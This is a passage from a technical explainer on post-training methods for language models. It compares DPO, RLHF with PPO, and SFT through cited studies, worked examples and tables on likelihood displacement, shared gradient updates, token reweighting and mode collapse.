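| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
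|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a space), Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes and other spellings |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

For Llama 3, the shift from "Yes" to other spellings of "yes" was harmless, but the shift from "No" to "Yes" reversed the answer, even though nobody had marked "Yes" as good.

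This happens because a network computes each token's logit by multiplying an internal vector for the context by a stored vector for that token. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remainder may resemble some third token's vector more than the preferred token's. For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 0.5) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is "No" minus "Never", or (0, 1). Moving the context vector 4 units that way leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 4 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, "No" falls to 0.53, "Never" falls almost to zero, and "Yes" rises to 0.46.

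Razin and colleagues extended this to full answers with a similarity score based on the network's internal vectors, and found that the pairs whose two answers were most similar contributed most to the fall. In one test, they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a set of these requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers.

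In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to what the DPO loss leaves undetermined. They prove that the same loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, so probability can move to unlisted answers without penalty. If some unlisted answer has at least as high a reward, the best policy under that objective cuts every listed answer to 37% of its reference probability or less. The DPO loss does not rule out this outcome, but the theorem doesn't prove that training will reach it. Their replacement loss strengthens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls. It reduced displacement in a test on summaries and performed about as well as DPO.

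Sometimes the preferred answer's probability should fall. Under the exact optimum, an answer becomes less likely whenever $e^{r/\beta}$ is below $Z$. If a labeler preferred Invoice to Spreadsheet as a cat's name, a good policy should make both names less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a related rule for a single gradient step. DPO raises an answer's probability when its true rate of winning comparisons is higher than the rate implied by the current model, and lowers it when the true rate is lower. The harm in the refusal test came from which answers gained probability, which the preference pairs contained no information about.

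### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimizing the same objective as RLHF. Their derivation supports this if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent the reweighted distribution $\pi^*$. The data must also contain enough judgments, on pairs that connect all the answers that matter, and training must reach the minimum of the loss. If RLHF also fits its reward model perfectly and finds its own optimum, both methods end at $\pi^*$.

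*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when the policy can't represent $\pi^*$. A real network can't set the probability of every text independently, because the same weights determine all of them. The paper's example has three answers, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single weight $\theta$ that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of answer 1 always lowers that of answer 2, which has the highest reward.

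If nearly all comparisons are between answer 1 and answer 3, DPO raises $\theta$ to match the labelers' preference for answer 1. With $\beta = 10$ and equal starting probabilities, $\theta$ rises to about 0.1 and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.97, even with honest labelers and unlimited labels. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower $\theta$ to about −0.05 and raise the expected reward to 1.02. The RLHF result assumes that the reward model learned all three rewards correctly, which takes some comparisons involving answer 2.

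The example proves that DPO can fail in this way but doesn't show how often it does, because a network with billions of weights is far more flexible than the model in the example. Gopalan and colleagues also modified DPO to correct the fault, and their version consistently beat the original on held-out human preferences, which suggests that the fault has some effect in practice.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence depends instead on the reference model. The two methods are equivalent, they argue, if and only if the optimal RLHF policy gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability. Suppose the rejected answer is 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, 73% of labelers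 choose the preferred answer, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The reward difference is then 1, so RLHF's optimum improves the preferred answer's odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148, which still leaves the rejected answer nearly seven times as likely.

The "only if" seems too strong, though. If the dataset reflects the labelers' actual split of 73 to 27, the DPO loss is also lowest when the odds have improved by exactly $e^{5}$. A flexible policy would then reach the same result under both methods, with the same unwanted preference. The results differ if each pair has only one fixed label, because DPO then keeps widening the gap, while RLHF stops if the reward difference is finite. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so the concern matters in practice, but the equivalence fails because of the single labels rather than a poor reference model. The argument does show that neither method guarantees a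 policy that favors the preferred answer, and the paper proposes an added constraint to ensure this.

Experiments comparing DPO with PPO test how close each method gets to the optimum they share. Rafailov and colleagues first used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying both the preference labels and the true reward. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. Since both methods had the same objective, the result suggests that PPO optimized it poorly in this setup.

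They then trained a model with 6 billion weights to summarize forum posts, using human preferences. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. For dialogue, they tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it better than the base model, Pythia 2.8B. They therefore used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, and found DPO similar or better.

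These tests show that DPO can match or beat a given PPO implementation on narrow tasks. But DPO's inventors ran them, on models of at most 6 billion weights, and PPO's results depend heavily on tuning. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lin and others that DPO's implicit reward generalizes much worse than an explicit reward model to data unlike the training set. An explicit reward model can also score new answers as the policy changes, while standard DPO learns only from the pairs it was given.

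Le Roux and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers, so their result concerns RLVR. They trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of sampled solutions. PPO stopped improving as the policy moved away from the model that had generated the solutions. DPO improved more, though less than their proposed method. PPO normally samples new answers every few steps, which this test did not allow, so the result is weak evidence of which method would do better in ordinary RLHF.

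## Why one update rule serves all three signals

PPO reaches its update through sampled answers and advantages, and DPO through a rewritten reward model, but both end up changing the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Pretraining and SFT do the same. All four updates have the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the context of token $y_t$ (the prompt and all earlier tokens) and the multiplier $w_t$ is a single number. A positive multiplier makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, use a form like this to compare training methods. The stages differ in where the text comes from and in what determines the multiplier.

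| Stage | Source of the text | Multiplier $w_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing documents | 1 on every token |
| SFT | Reference answers | 1 on answer tokens, 0 on prompt tokens |
| PPO | Answers the policy sampled at most a few steps earlier | $\rho_t A_t$, or 0 where clipping applies |
| DPO | Stored pairs of answers | $+\beta s$ on every token of the preferred answer, $-\beta s$ on every token of the rejected one |

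In the DPO row, $s$ is the sigmoid factor from the DPO gradient, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. The table leaves out constant factors, such as one over the number of tokens in a batch. The reward model and PPO's value network don't fit the formula, because they output scores instead of token probabilities.

### One context, three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in some context. The next table shows how a step of length one on the logits changes these probabilities in four situations. For PPO, the step is the first after sampling, when the ratio $\rho_t$ is one. For DPO, the step is at the start of training, with one-token answers and $\beta = 0.1$.

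| Situation | Multiplier | Change in the three logits | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or SFT: the text continues with the second token | 1 | −0.60, +0.70, −0.10 | 0.32, 0.59, 0.09 |
| PPO: the policy samples the second token, with advantage +1 | 1 | −0.60, +0.70, −0.10 | 0.32, 0.59, 0.09 |
| PPO: the policy samples the first token, with advantage −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.20, +0.15, +0.05 | 0.52, 0.37, 0.11 |
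| DPO: a labeler prefers the second token to the first | +0.05 and −0.05 | −0.05, +0.05, 0 | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10 |

When the second token is the target, the update is the same whether the token came from a web page, a contractor or the policy, so nobody could tell its source from the new weights.

The negative advantage lowers the first token's logit by 0.20 and raises the other two. The second token's logit rises three times as much as the third's only because the model already gave the second token three times the probability. It would still rise more if the third token were the right answer. A bad score therefore makes the sampled token less likely without identifying a better one.

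DPO leaves the third logit unchanged because its two terms would change it by equal amounts in opposite directions.

### What backpropagation needs

In all four cases, backpropagation differentiates only the tokens' log-probabilities. It treats the score used to compute the multiplier as a constant, as in REINFORCE, so the score can come from a person, a program or another network.

That number must stay fixed during the backward pass, even if it depends on the policy. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), for example, multiplies the loss on each reference token by the token's current probability $p$. Suppose the second token is the reference. If the program holds the multiplier at 0.3, the step is 0.3 times the SFT step and the token becomes more likely. If backpropagation also differentiated the multiplier, the loss would be $-p \log p$, with gradient $-(1+\log p)\,\nabla p$. At $p = 0.3$ the factor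 $1+\log p$ is about −0.2, so training would make the token less likely. Li and colleagues note that, with the multipliers fixed, the formula gives the gradient for the current step but may not be the gradient of any single loss that stays the same throughout training.

Backpropagation uses only the context, the token's index in the vocabulary and the multiplier on its loss, so it works the same way regardless of why the token is in the text. A developer can therefore turn a working SFT program into a simple reinforcement learning program by feeding it sampled answers and multiplying each token's loss by the advantage. The hard parts of RLHF are producing the answers and scoring them.

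### InstructGPT's mixed gradients

A gradient has one entry per weight, in the same order whatever data produced it, so gradients from different stages can simply be added together. Ouyang and colleagues did this with PPO and pretraining. They wanted to reduce the loss in benchmark scores from RLHF, which they call an "alignment tax". They extended the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(d)\big]$$

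with $\gamma = 27.8$. For each group of 64 sampled answers, the program computed the PPO gradient and stored it in a buffer. It then computed the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, multiplied it by 27.8 and added it to the same buffer. Only then did the optimizer take a step. If PPO gave some weight an entry of −2 and the pretraining text gave it +0.1, the total would be +0.78, and the weight would move in the direction the pretraining text favoured.

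The table gives scores for the models with 175 billion weights when the prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
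| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The added gradients recovered most or all of the performance lost during PPO, and labelers' preferences hardly changed. The added gradients helped less when prompts contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8, the PPO model without the added gradients 13.1 and the PPO model with them 15.2. Most of the loss relative to GPT-3 was already present in the SFT model, so PPO was not its main cause.

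The team mixed in eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during the run. Mixed training also produced less truthful models than PPO alone, especially at the smallest size. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, gave true and informative answers 52% of the time after PPO alone and 29% after mixed training. For the largest model, the figures were 75% and 69%.

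The shared form of the updates makes it possible to add two signals but doesn't determine how strong each should be, so the value 27.8 for $\gamma$ came from trial and error. In the smallest model, values of 20 or more removed the declines on SQuADv2 and DROP, but raising $\gamma$ also lowered the reward. After training for twice as long, the same model again scored slightly below GPT-3 on both benchmarks.

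### SFT rewritten as reinforcement learning

A reference token and a sampled token with advantage +1 give the same step, so SFT looks like reinforcement learning in which every answer gets the same positive score. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset with the advantage always set to 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rewrites the SFT gradient as an average over the policy's own samples.

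Suppose the policy chooses among the three tokens and earns a reward of 1 for the second and nothing for the others. It samples the second token 30% of the time, so the average policy gradient on the logits is

$$0.3 \times (-0.6,\; +0.7,\; -0.1) = (-0.18,\; +0.21,\; -0.03)$$

which is 0.3 times the SFT step. To get the full SFT step, the reward for the second token must be 1/0.3, or about 3.3. For a whole reference answer $y^*$, the same argument gives

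$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the reward $R(y)$ is $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for an exact copy of the reference and zero for any other answer. SFT's gradient is therefore a policy gradient with an unusual reward, which is larger the less likely the policy was to write the reference answer. AdamW would largely cancel a factor of 0.3 if it applied to every token in a run. But the factor differs from token to token, so SFT and the plain 0-or-1 reward give different tokens the most influence.

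The algebra is correct, but nobody could train a model this way. The policy would almost never sample a long reference answer word for word and earn the reward. SFT avoids the problem because someone supplies the answer.

SFT also doesn't maximize this reward. In the example, the second token has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1/0.3, so the average reward is 1. After the SFT step, its probability is 0.59 and its reward is 1/0.59, so the average is still 1. The average is the same for every policy, so training can't raise it. As Li and colleagues point out, the identity is between gradients, with $1/\pi_\theta$ held fixed.

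SFT maximizes the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, while training with a 0-or-1 reward maximizes the probability itself. Doubling the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore increases the SFT objective as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. With the 0-or-1 reward, the second change increases the objective 40 times as much as the first.

SFT on data filtered for quality is also linked, more loosely, to reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as maximizing a lower bound on the expected reward. Let $u$ be the policy's probability of giving a good answer divided by the data source's probability of giving it. The expected reward depends on $u$, and SFT in effect replaces $u$ with $1 + \log u$, which is never larger. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note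 that the two are equal only when $u = 1$. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the data source to give a good answer, the bound uses 3.3 instead of 10. SFT is therefore a good substitute for reinforcement learning only while the policy stays close to the source of its data.

The SFT and REINFORCE updates match most closely when the policy wrote the training data itself. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) considers a policy that samples answers, keeps the valid ones and trains on them with SFT. If two of eight answers are valid, SFT adds up their gradients and divides by two, while REINFORCE with a 0-or-1 reward divides the same sum by eight, so the steps differ only in length. If the data also includes valid answers from another source, the updates match only with correction factors for the difference between the two sources.

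### Methods built on the identity

Wu and colleagues conclude that the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ makes SFT unstable and causes it to overfit unlikely answers. Their remedy, DFT, multiplies the update by the probability, which cancels the factor and leaves a reward of 1. The exact correction would use the probability of the whole answer, but this is practically zero for a long answer, so they correct each token separately. DFT is therefore inspired by the identity but doesn't strictly follow from it.

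They trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. DFT had the highest average each time:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

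The gains are large, but the explanation given for them is doubtful. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "gradient explosion" when a reference token has a low probability. But SFT never samples from the policy, so the large factor, 1 divided by the token's probability, never appears on its own. Li and colleagues observe that the probability of sampling the token cancels it. If a reference token has a probability of 0.001, SFT pushes its logit up by 0.999, not by 1,000.

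A simpler explanation is that DFT barely trains on surprising tokens. For a reference token with probability $p$, SFT pushes the logit by $1-p$ and DFT by $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.01, the push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, but when $p$ is 0.9 it hardly changes, from 0.10 to 0.09. In line with Gu and colleagues' objection, this should help when the surprising tokens are arbitrary wording and hurt when they contain what the model needs to learn.

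Results outside mathematics fit that explanation. Li and colleagues compared several methods that change the multiplier on reference tokens. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The version of plain SFT shown trains a small set of added weights.

| Method | Multiplier on a reference token | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 22.0 | 39.7 |
| Plain SFT | 1 | 20.0 | 45.7 |
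| DFT | Its probability | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| ProFit | 1 above a probability threshold, otherwise 0 | 32.7 | 44.2 |
| TALR | Higher for likelier tokens, with a minimum | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| EAFT | Higher when the model is uncertain | 19.8 | 42.1 |

The three methods that favour likely tokens did far better than plain SFT in mathematics but worse in programming. DFT also did worse than plain SFT in programming with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but better with the 1.5-billion-weight version.

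Zhu, Su and colleagues found a similar contrast between mathematics and medicine. With 10,000 training examples, DFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average from 12.6 to 27.8, compared with 16.7 for SFT. On medical questions, DFT lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average from 31.4 to 29.2, while SFT raised it to 33.4. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which DFT gives more weight to examples the model already assigns high probability, which raises their probability further and concentrates training on fewer and fewer examples. Their method adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the original model, and it reached 42.0 on the medical questions. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT scored higher than SFT (38.1 to 35.7), so its weakness in medicine depends partly on the amount of data.

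The identity can also lead to nearly the opposite correction. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats SFT as a policy gradient with reward 1, but identifies the missing baseline as the problem. It subtracts the model's current success rate on the question from that reward. The reference answer gets a multiplier of 0.1 if the model already solves the question 90% of the time, and 0.9 if it succeeds 10% of the time. This method gives more weight to questions the model usually gets wrong, while DFT gives more weight to tokens the model already finds likely. They don't strictly contradict each other, since one weights questions and the other tokens, but the identity alone doesn't determine which examples deserve more weight.

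Other methods borrow different parts of reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to tighten their lower bound, and report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Zhu, Xie and colleagues add PPO's clipping to SFT, so a reference token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 28% since the last snapshot of the policy. They say the result is still supervised training, not reinforcement learning.

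Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, collect many of these methods under one estimator. In the notation used here, its multiplier is

$$w = m \cdot \hat{A} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{den}}}$$

where $m$ is 0 or 1 and switches off unsafe updates, as clipping does, $\hat A$ is the advantage, and $\pi_{\text{den}}$ is a probability that depends on the method. SFT uses the current policy as the denominator and an advantage of 1, so its multiplier is 1. PPO uses the policy that sampled the answer, which gives $\rho_t A_t$. Some methods for stored data set the denominator to 1, and with an advantage of 1 that gives DFT's multiplier.

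They also derive SFT and reinforcement learning from one objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrations, and conclude that the two have no intrinsic conflict. That conclusion is too strong, because any two losses can be added even when their gradients conflict. If a demonstration contains the second token and the policy earns an advantage of +1 for the first, the SFT step on the logits is (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) and the reinforcement learning step is (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1). The two steps have opposite signs for the first two tokens.

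Their practical method, Hybrid Post-Training, chooses between the two signals. The policy answers each question several times. If too few answers are correct, it learns from the demonstration, and otherwise it learns by reinforcement from its own answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this beat the strongest alternative by 7 points on AIME 2024. Gan and colleagues mix the signals instead. For each question, they score one demonstration, three answers from a larger model and four from the policy, and use the average score of all eight as the baseline. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 54.9 with this method, 49.7 with DFT, 49.4 with GRPO and 46.8 with SFT.

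Both methods use automatic checks as rewards, as in RLVR, and the comparisons of SFT variants above involve no preference labels. These experiments are evidence about how to use reference answers, but they don't test whether SFT could replace learning from human comparisons.

### What the identity leaves out

The rewritten gradient averages over the policy's choice of the next token, but the tokens before it still come from the demonstration. Li and colleagues stress that sampling one token from the policy differs from sampling a whole answer. If a reference answer begins "First, factor the equation", SFT trains the second word only after "First", so a policy that would have begun with "Let" gets no training on what to write after "Let". Reinforcement learning trains on the contexts the policy creates, including those that follow its own mistakes.

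In *Q&A 3*, where he answers questions from the course's viewers, Lambert agrees that the loss functions are similar and calls SFT the "all-positive" special case. But he sees a huge difference in the negative gradients, which reinforcement learning uses to lower the probability of samples that score below the baseline. This lets the model learn from its own mistakes, which SFT cannot do.

The sign of the multiplier alone doesn't establish this difference, however, because SFT can also be written with negative multipliers. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from SFT's rewritten reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the three-token example, the second token then has a multiplier of +2.33 and the others have −1, but the average step is still (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1). The −1 applies to every token except the reference, good or bad, because nobody has judged those tokens. In reinforcement learning,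 a negative advantage comes from scoring an actual answer. Lambert's point holds if it is about information, because SFT's training signal doesn't indicate that a particular answer was worse than another.

The common form also doesn't determine what the model will learn. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that, with fixed, non-negative multipliers, training fits a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the source times its multiplier. If a source produces the three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their multipliers are 1, 1 and 4, the target is 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31. Two developers using the same loss and optimizer can therefore train towards different models if they choose different data or multipliers.

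### Moving a signal to another stage

Because all the stages share one update rule, developers can use a signal outside its usual stage. InstructGPT's training brought pretraining text into the preference stage, and *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) brought preferences into pretraining. Its most relevant method, conditional training, tags each piece of text as good or bad and then uses the ordinary next-token loss. Every token still has a multiplier of 1, and the judgment is in the context. The model learns how bad text continues after a "bad" tag, and a user can ask for good text by starting with a "good" tag. This gets around a limit of ordinary pretraining, which can't mark a text as one to avoid.

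Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares models that had feedback from automatic scorers, such as a toxicity classifier, throughout pretraining with models that had it only near the end. On prompts meant to provoke bad answers, feedback throughout always gave better results than feedback on only the last 330 million tokens, and usually better than feedback on the last 1.6 billion. This suggests that learning a preference from the start is easier than correcting a model later. But the scorers stood in for human judges, and the late feedback also used conditional training, so the experiment didn't compare early feedback with RLHF.

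Other researchers have brought reinforcement learning into pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. It earns a reward if the prediction matches the text and nothing otherwise. The text is used to score the prediction rather than to supply a target for every token the model writes, because it contains none of that reasoning. The policy gradient then makes the reasoning more likely when it leads to a correct prediction. *RLP* (2025) instead uses a graded reward that measures how much the reasoning improves the prediction. If the correct token has a probability of 0.3 without the reasoning and 0.6 with it, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Neither method needs human labels or a separate program to check answers, so ordinary web text can be used for reinforcement learning.

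## What each signal aims at: copying a distribution or favouring the preferred answer

The updates in pretraining, SFT and RLHF have the same form, but repeating them produces different models. The difference is clearest if we assume that the network can represent any distribution and has been trained to the optimum.

For the next-token loss, the optimum is a copy of the data. If $p$ is the distribution that produced the text, the average loss is

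$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no change to the weights can reduce it. Training can only reduce the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. In pretraining, these are the frequencies in a collection of documents. In SFT, they are how often the people who wrote the reference answers would write each answer.

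RLHF has a different target, $\pi^*$, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Its objective equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a constant, so the model comes first in the divergence instead of second. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) presents both results and uses the customary names, forward KL for the divergence from the target to the model and reverse KL for the divergence from the model to the target.

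### A 70–30 split

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and the model can answer only "coffee" or "tea". It starts by giving each a probability of one half. If 70% of the people who write reference answers suggest coffee, SFT trains the model to suggest coffee 70% of the time.

Now suppose that labelers compare the two answers instead, and 70% of them prefer coffee. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards then differ by log(70/30), or about 0.85. Since the odds start out even, RLHF's optimum gives

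$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{coffee})}{\pi^*(\text{tea})} = e^{\log(7/3)/\beta} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the ratio of coffee to tea is 70 to 30, the same as imitation. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 4,800 to 1. With InstructGPT's value of 0.02, it is about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ to 1, so in practice no user would see "tea". Even if only 51% of labelers prefer coffee, a coefficient of 0.02 makes the model answer "coffee" 88% of the time.

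The match at $\beta = 1$ depends on the model starting at 50–50. A model that started at 30–70 would end at 50–50. If SFT had first copied writers who split 70–30, RLHF would end at 84–16, because the same majority would count in both stages.

These figures assume that labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that the policy can set the two probabilities freely, and that training reaches the optimum. The last assumption is the least realistic. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 4,000 gradient steps and probably stopped well short of such extreme odds. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of training than to where a particular run will end.

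Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They cite earlier evidence that language models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to a population's dominant opinion. To counter this, they replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Maximizing $\mathbb{E}[r] + H(\pi)$ leads to probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives 70–30 whatever the model's starting point. A bonus over all possible texts would also reward gibberish, so they apply it only among responses that resemble natural language. They trained two models with PPO and measured the KL divergence between each policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B.

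Whether 70–30 is the right result depends on why the labelers disagree. If they differ in taste, a model that never suggests tea ignores a large minority. If the question is factual and 30% of the labelers are mistaken, matching their split means giving the wrong answer 30% of the time. The labels look the same in both cases, so standard RLHF with a small $\beta$ trains the model to almost always give the majority's answer in either case.

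### Does the order of the KL divergence matter?

Many explanations of narrow output start from the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a model that never gives one of the two equally likely answers has an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of only log 2. The common reading is that forward KL therefore "covers" all the modes (peaks) of the target, while reverse KL "seeks" one of them. Lambert describes SFT and reinforcement learning in these terms.

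But both divergences reach their minimum of zero only when the model equals the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the common reading holds when a model can't match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A language model is far more flexible than a single bell curve.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows how much the flexibility of the trained distribution matters. They trained a simple distribution to cover a new peak and measured how much of an old one it lost. With a single bell curve, forward KL lost slightly less of the old peak than reverse KL (an overlap of 0.64, against 0.70). With two bell curves, forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL lost almost nothing, which is the opposite of what the common reading predicts.

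GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to the target $\pi^*$. A small $\beta$ magnifies the effect of any difference in reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by about $10^{43}$. When two answers have equal rewards, the target keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model does, so a correct answer that is rare under the reference model stays rare.

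Reversing the penalty doesn't prevent this. If developers penalize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ instead of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The table gives the probability of "tea" in the earlier example, starting from one half.

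| $\beta$ | Usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Reversed penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 5.6% |
| 0.02 | $4 \times 10^{-17}$% | 1.2% |

The order makes a large difference here, but tea becomes rare under both penalties as $\beta$ falls. With the reversed penalty, its share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which concerns RLVR, proves more generally that under the reversed penalty, all strategies except the best-rewarded one together keep at most $\beta/\Delta$ of their reference probability, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards.

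GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number, either 1 or 2, with the same automatic reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the repeated runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most ended on 1, which the model already favoured. The target can't explain the runs that ended on 2, because with equal rewards it keeps the model's starting proportions. Chance in the sampling probably contributed, as Williams had warned it could.

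Their remedy adjusts the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold so that the target gives them equal probability. On creative prompts scored by a reward model, GRPO averaged 3.96 distinct kinds of answer per prompt. The adjusted rewards averaged 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the reversed one. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain over GRPO is clearer for the reversed penalty.

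Other evidence also suggests that the order matters in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with the usual penalty in reinforcement learning on maths problems, probably because the reversed penalty kept the output more varied than was useful. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is accordingly more cautious than the 2025 version, and lists the type of penalty among the things that shape the target, along with the reward, the reference model and $\beta$.

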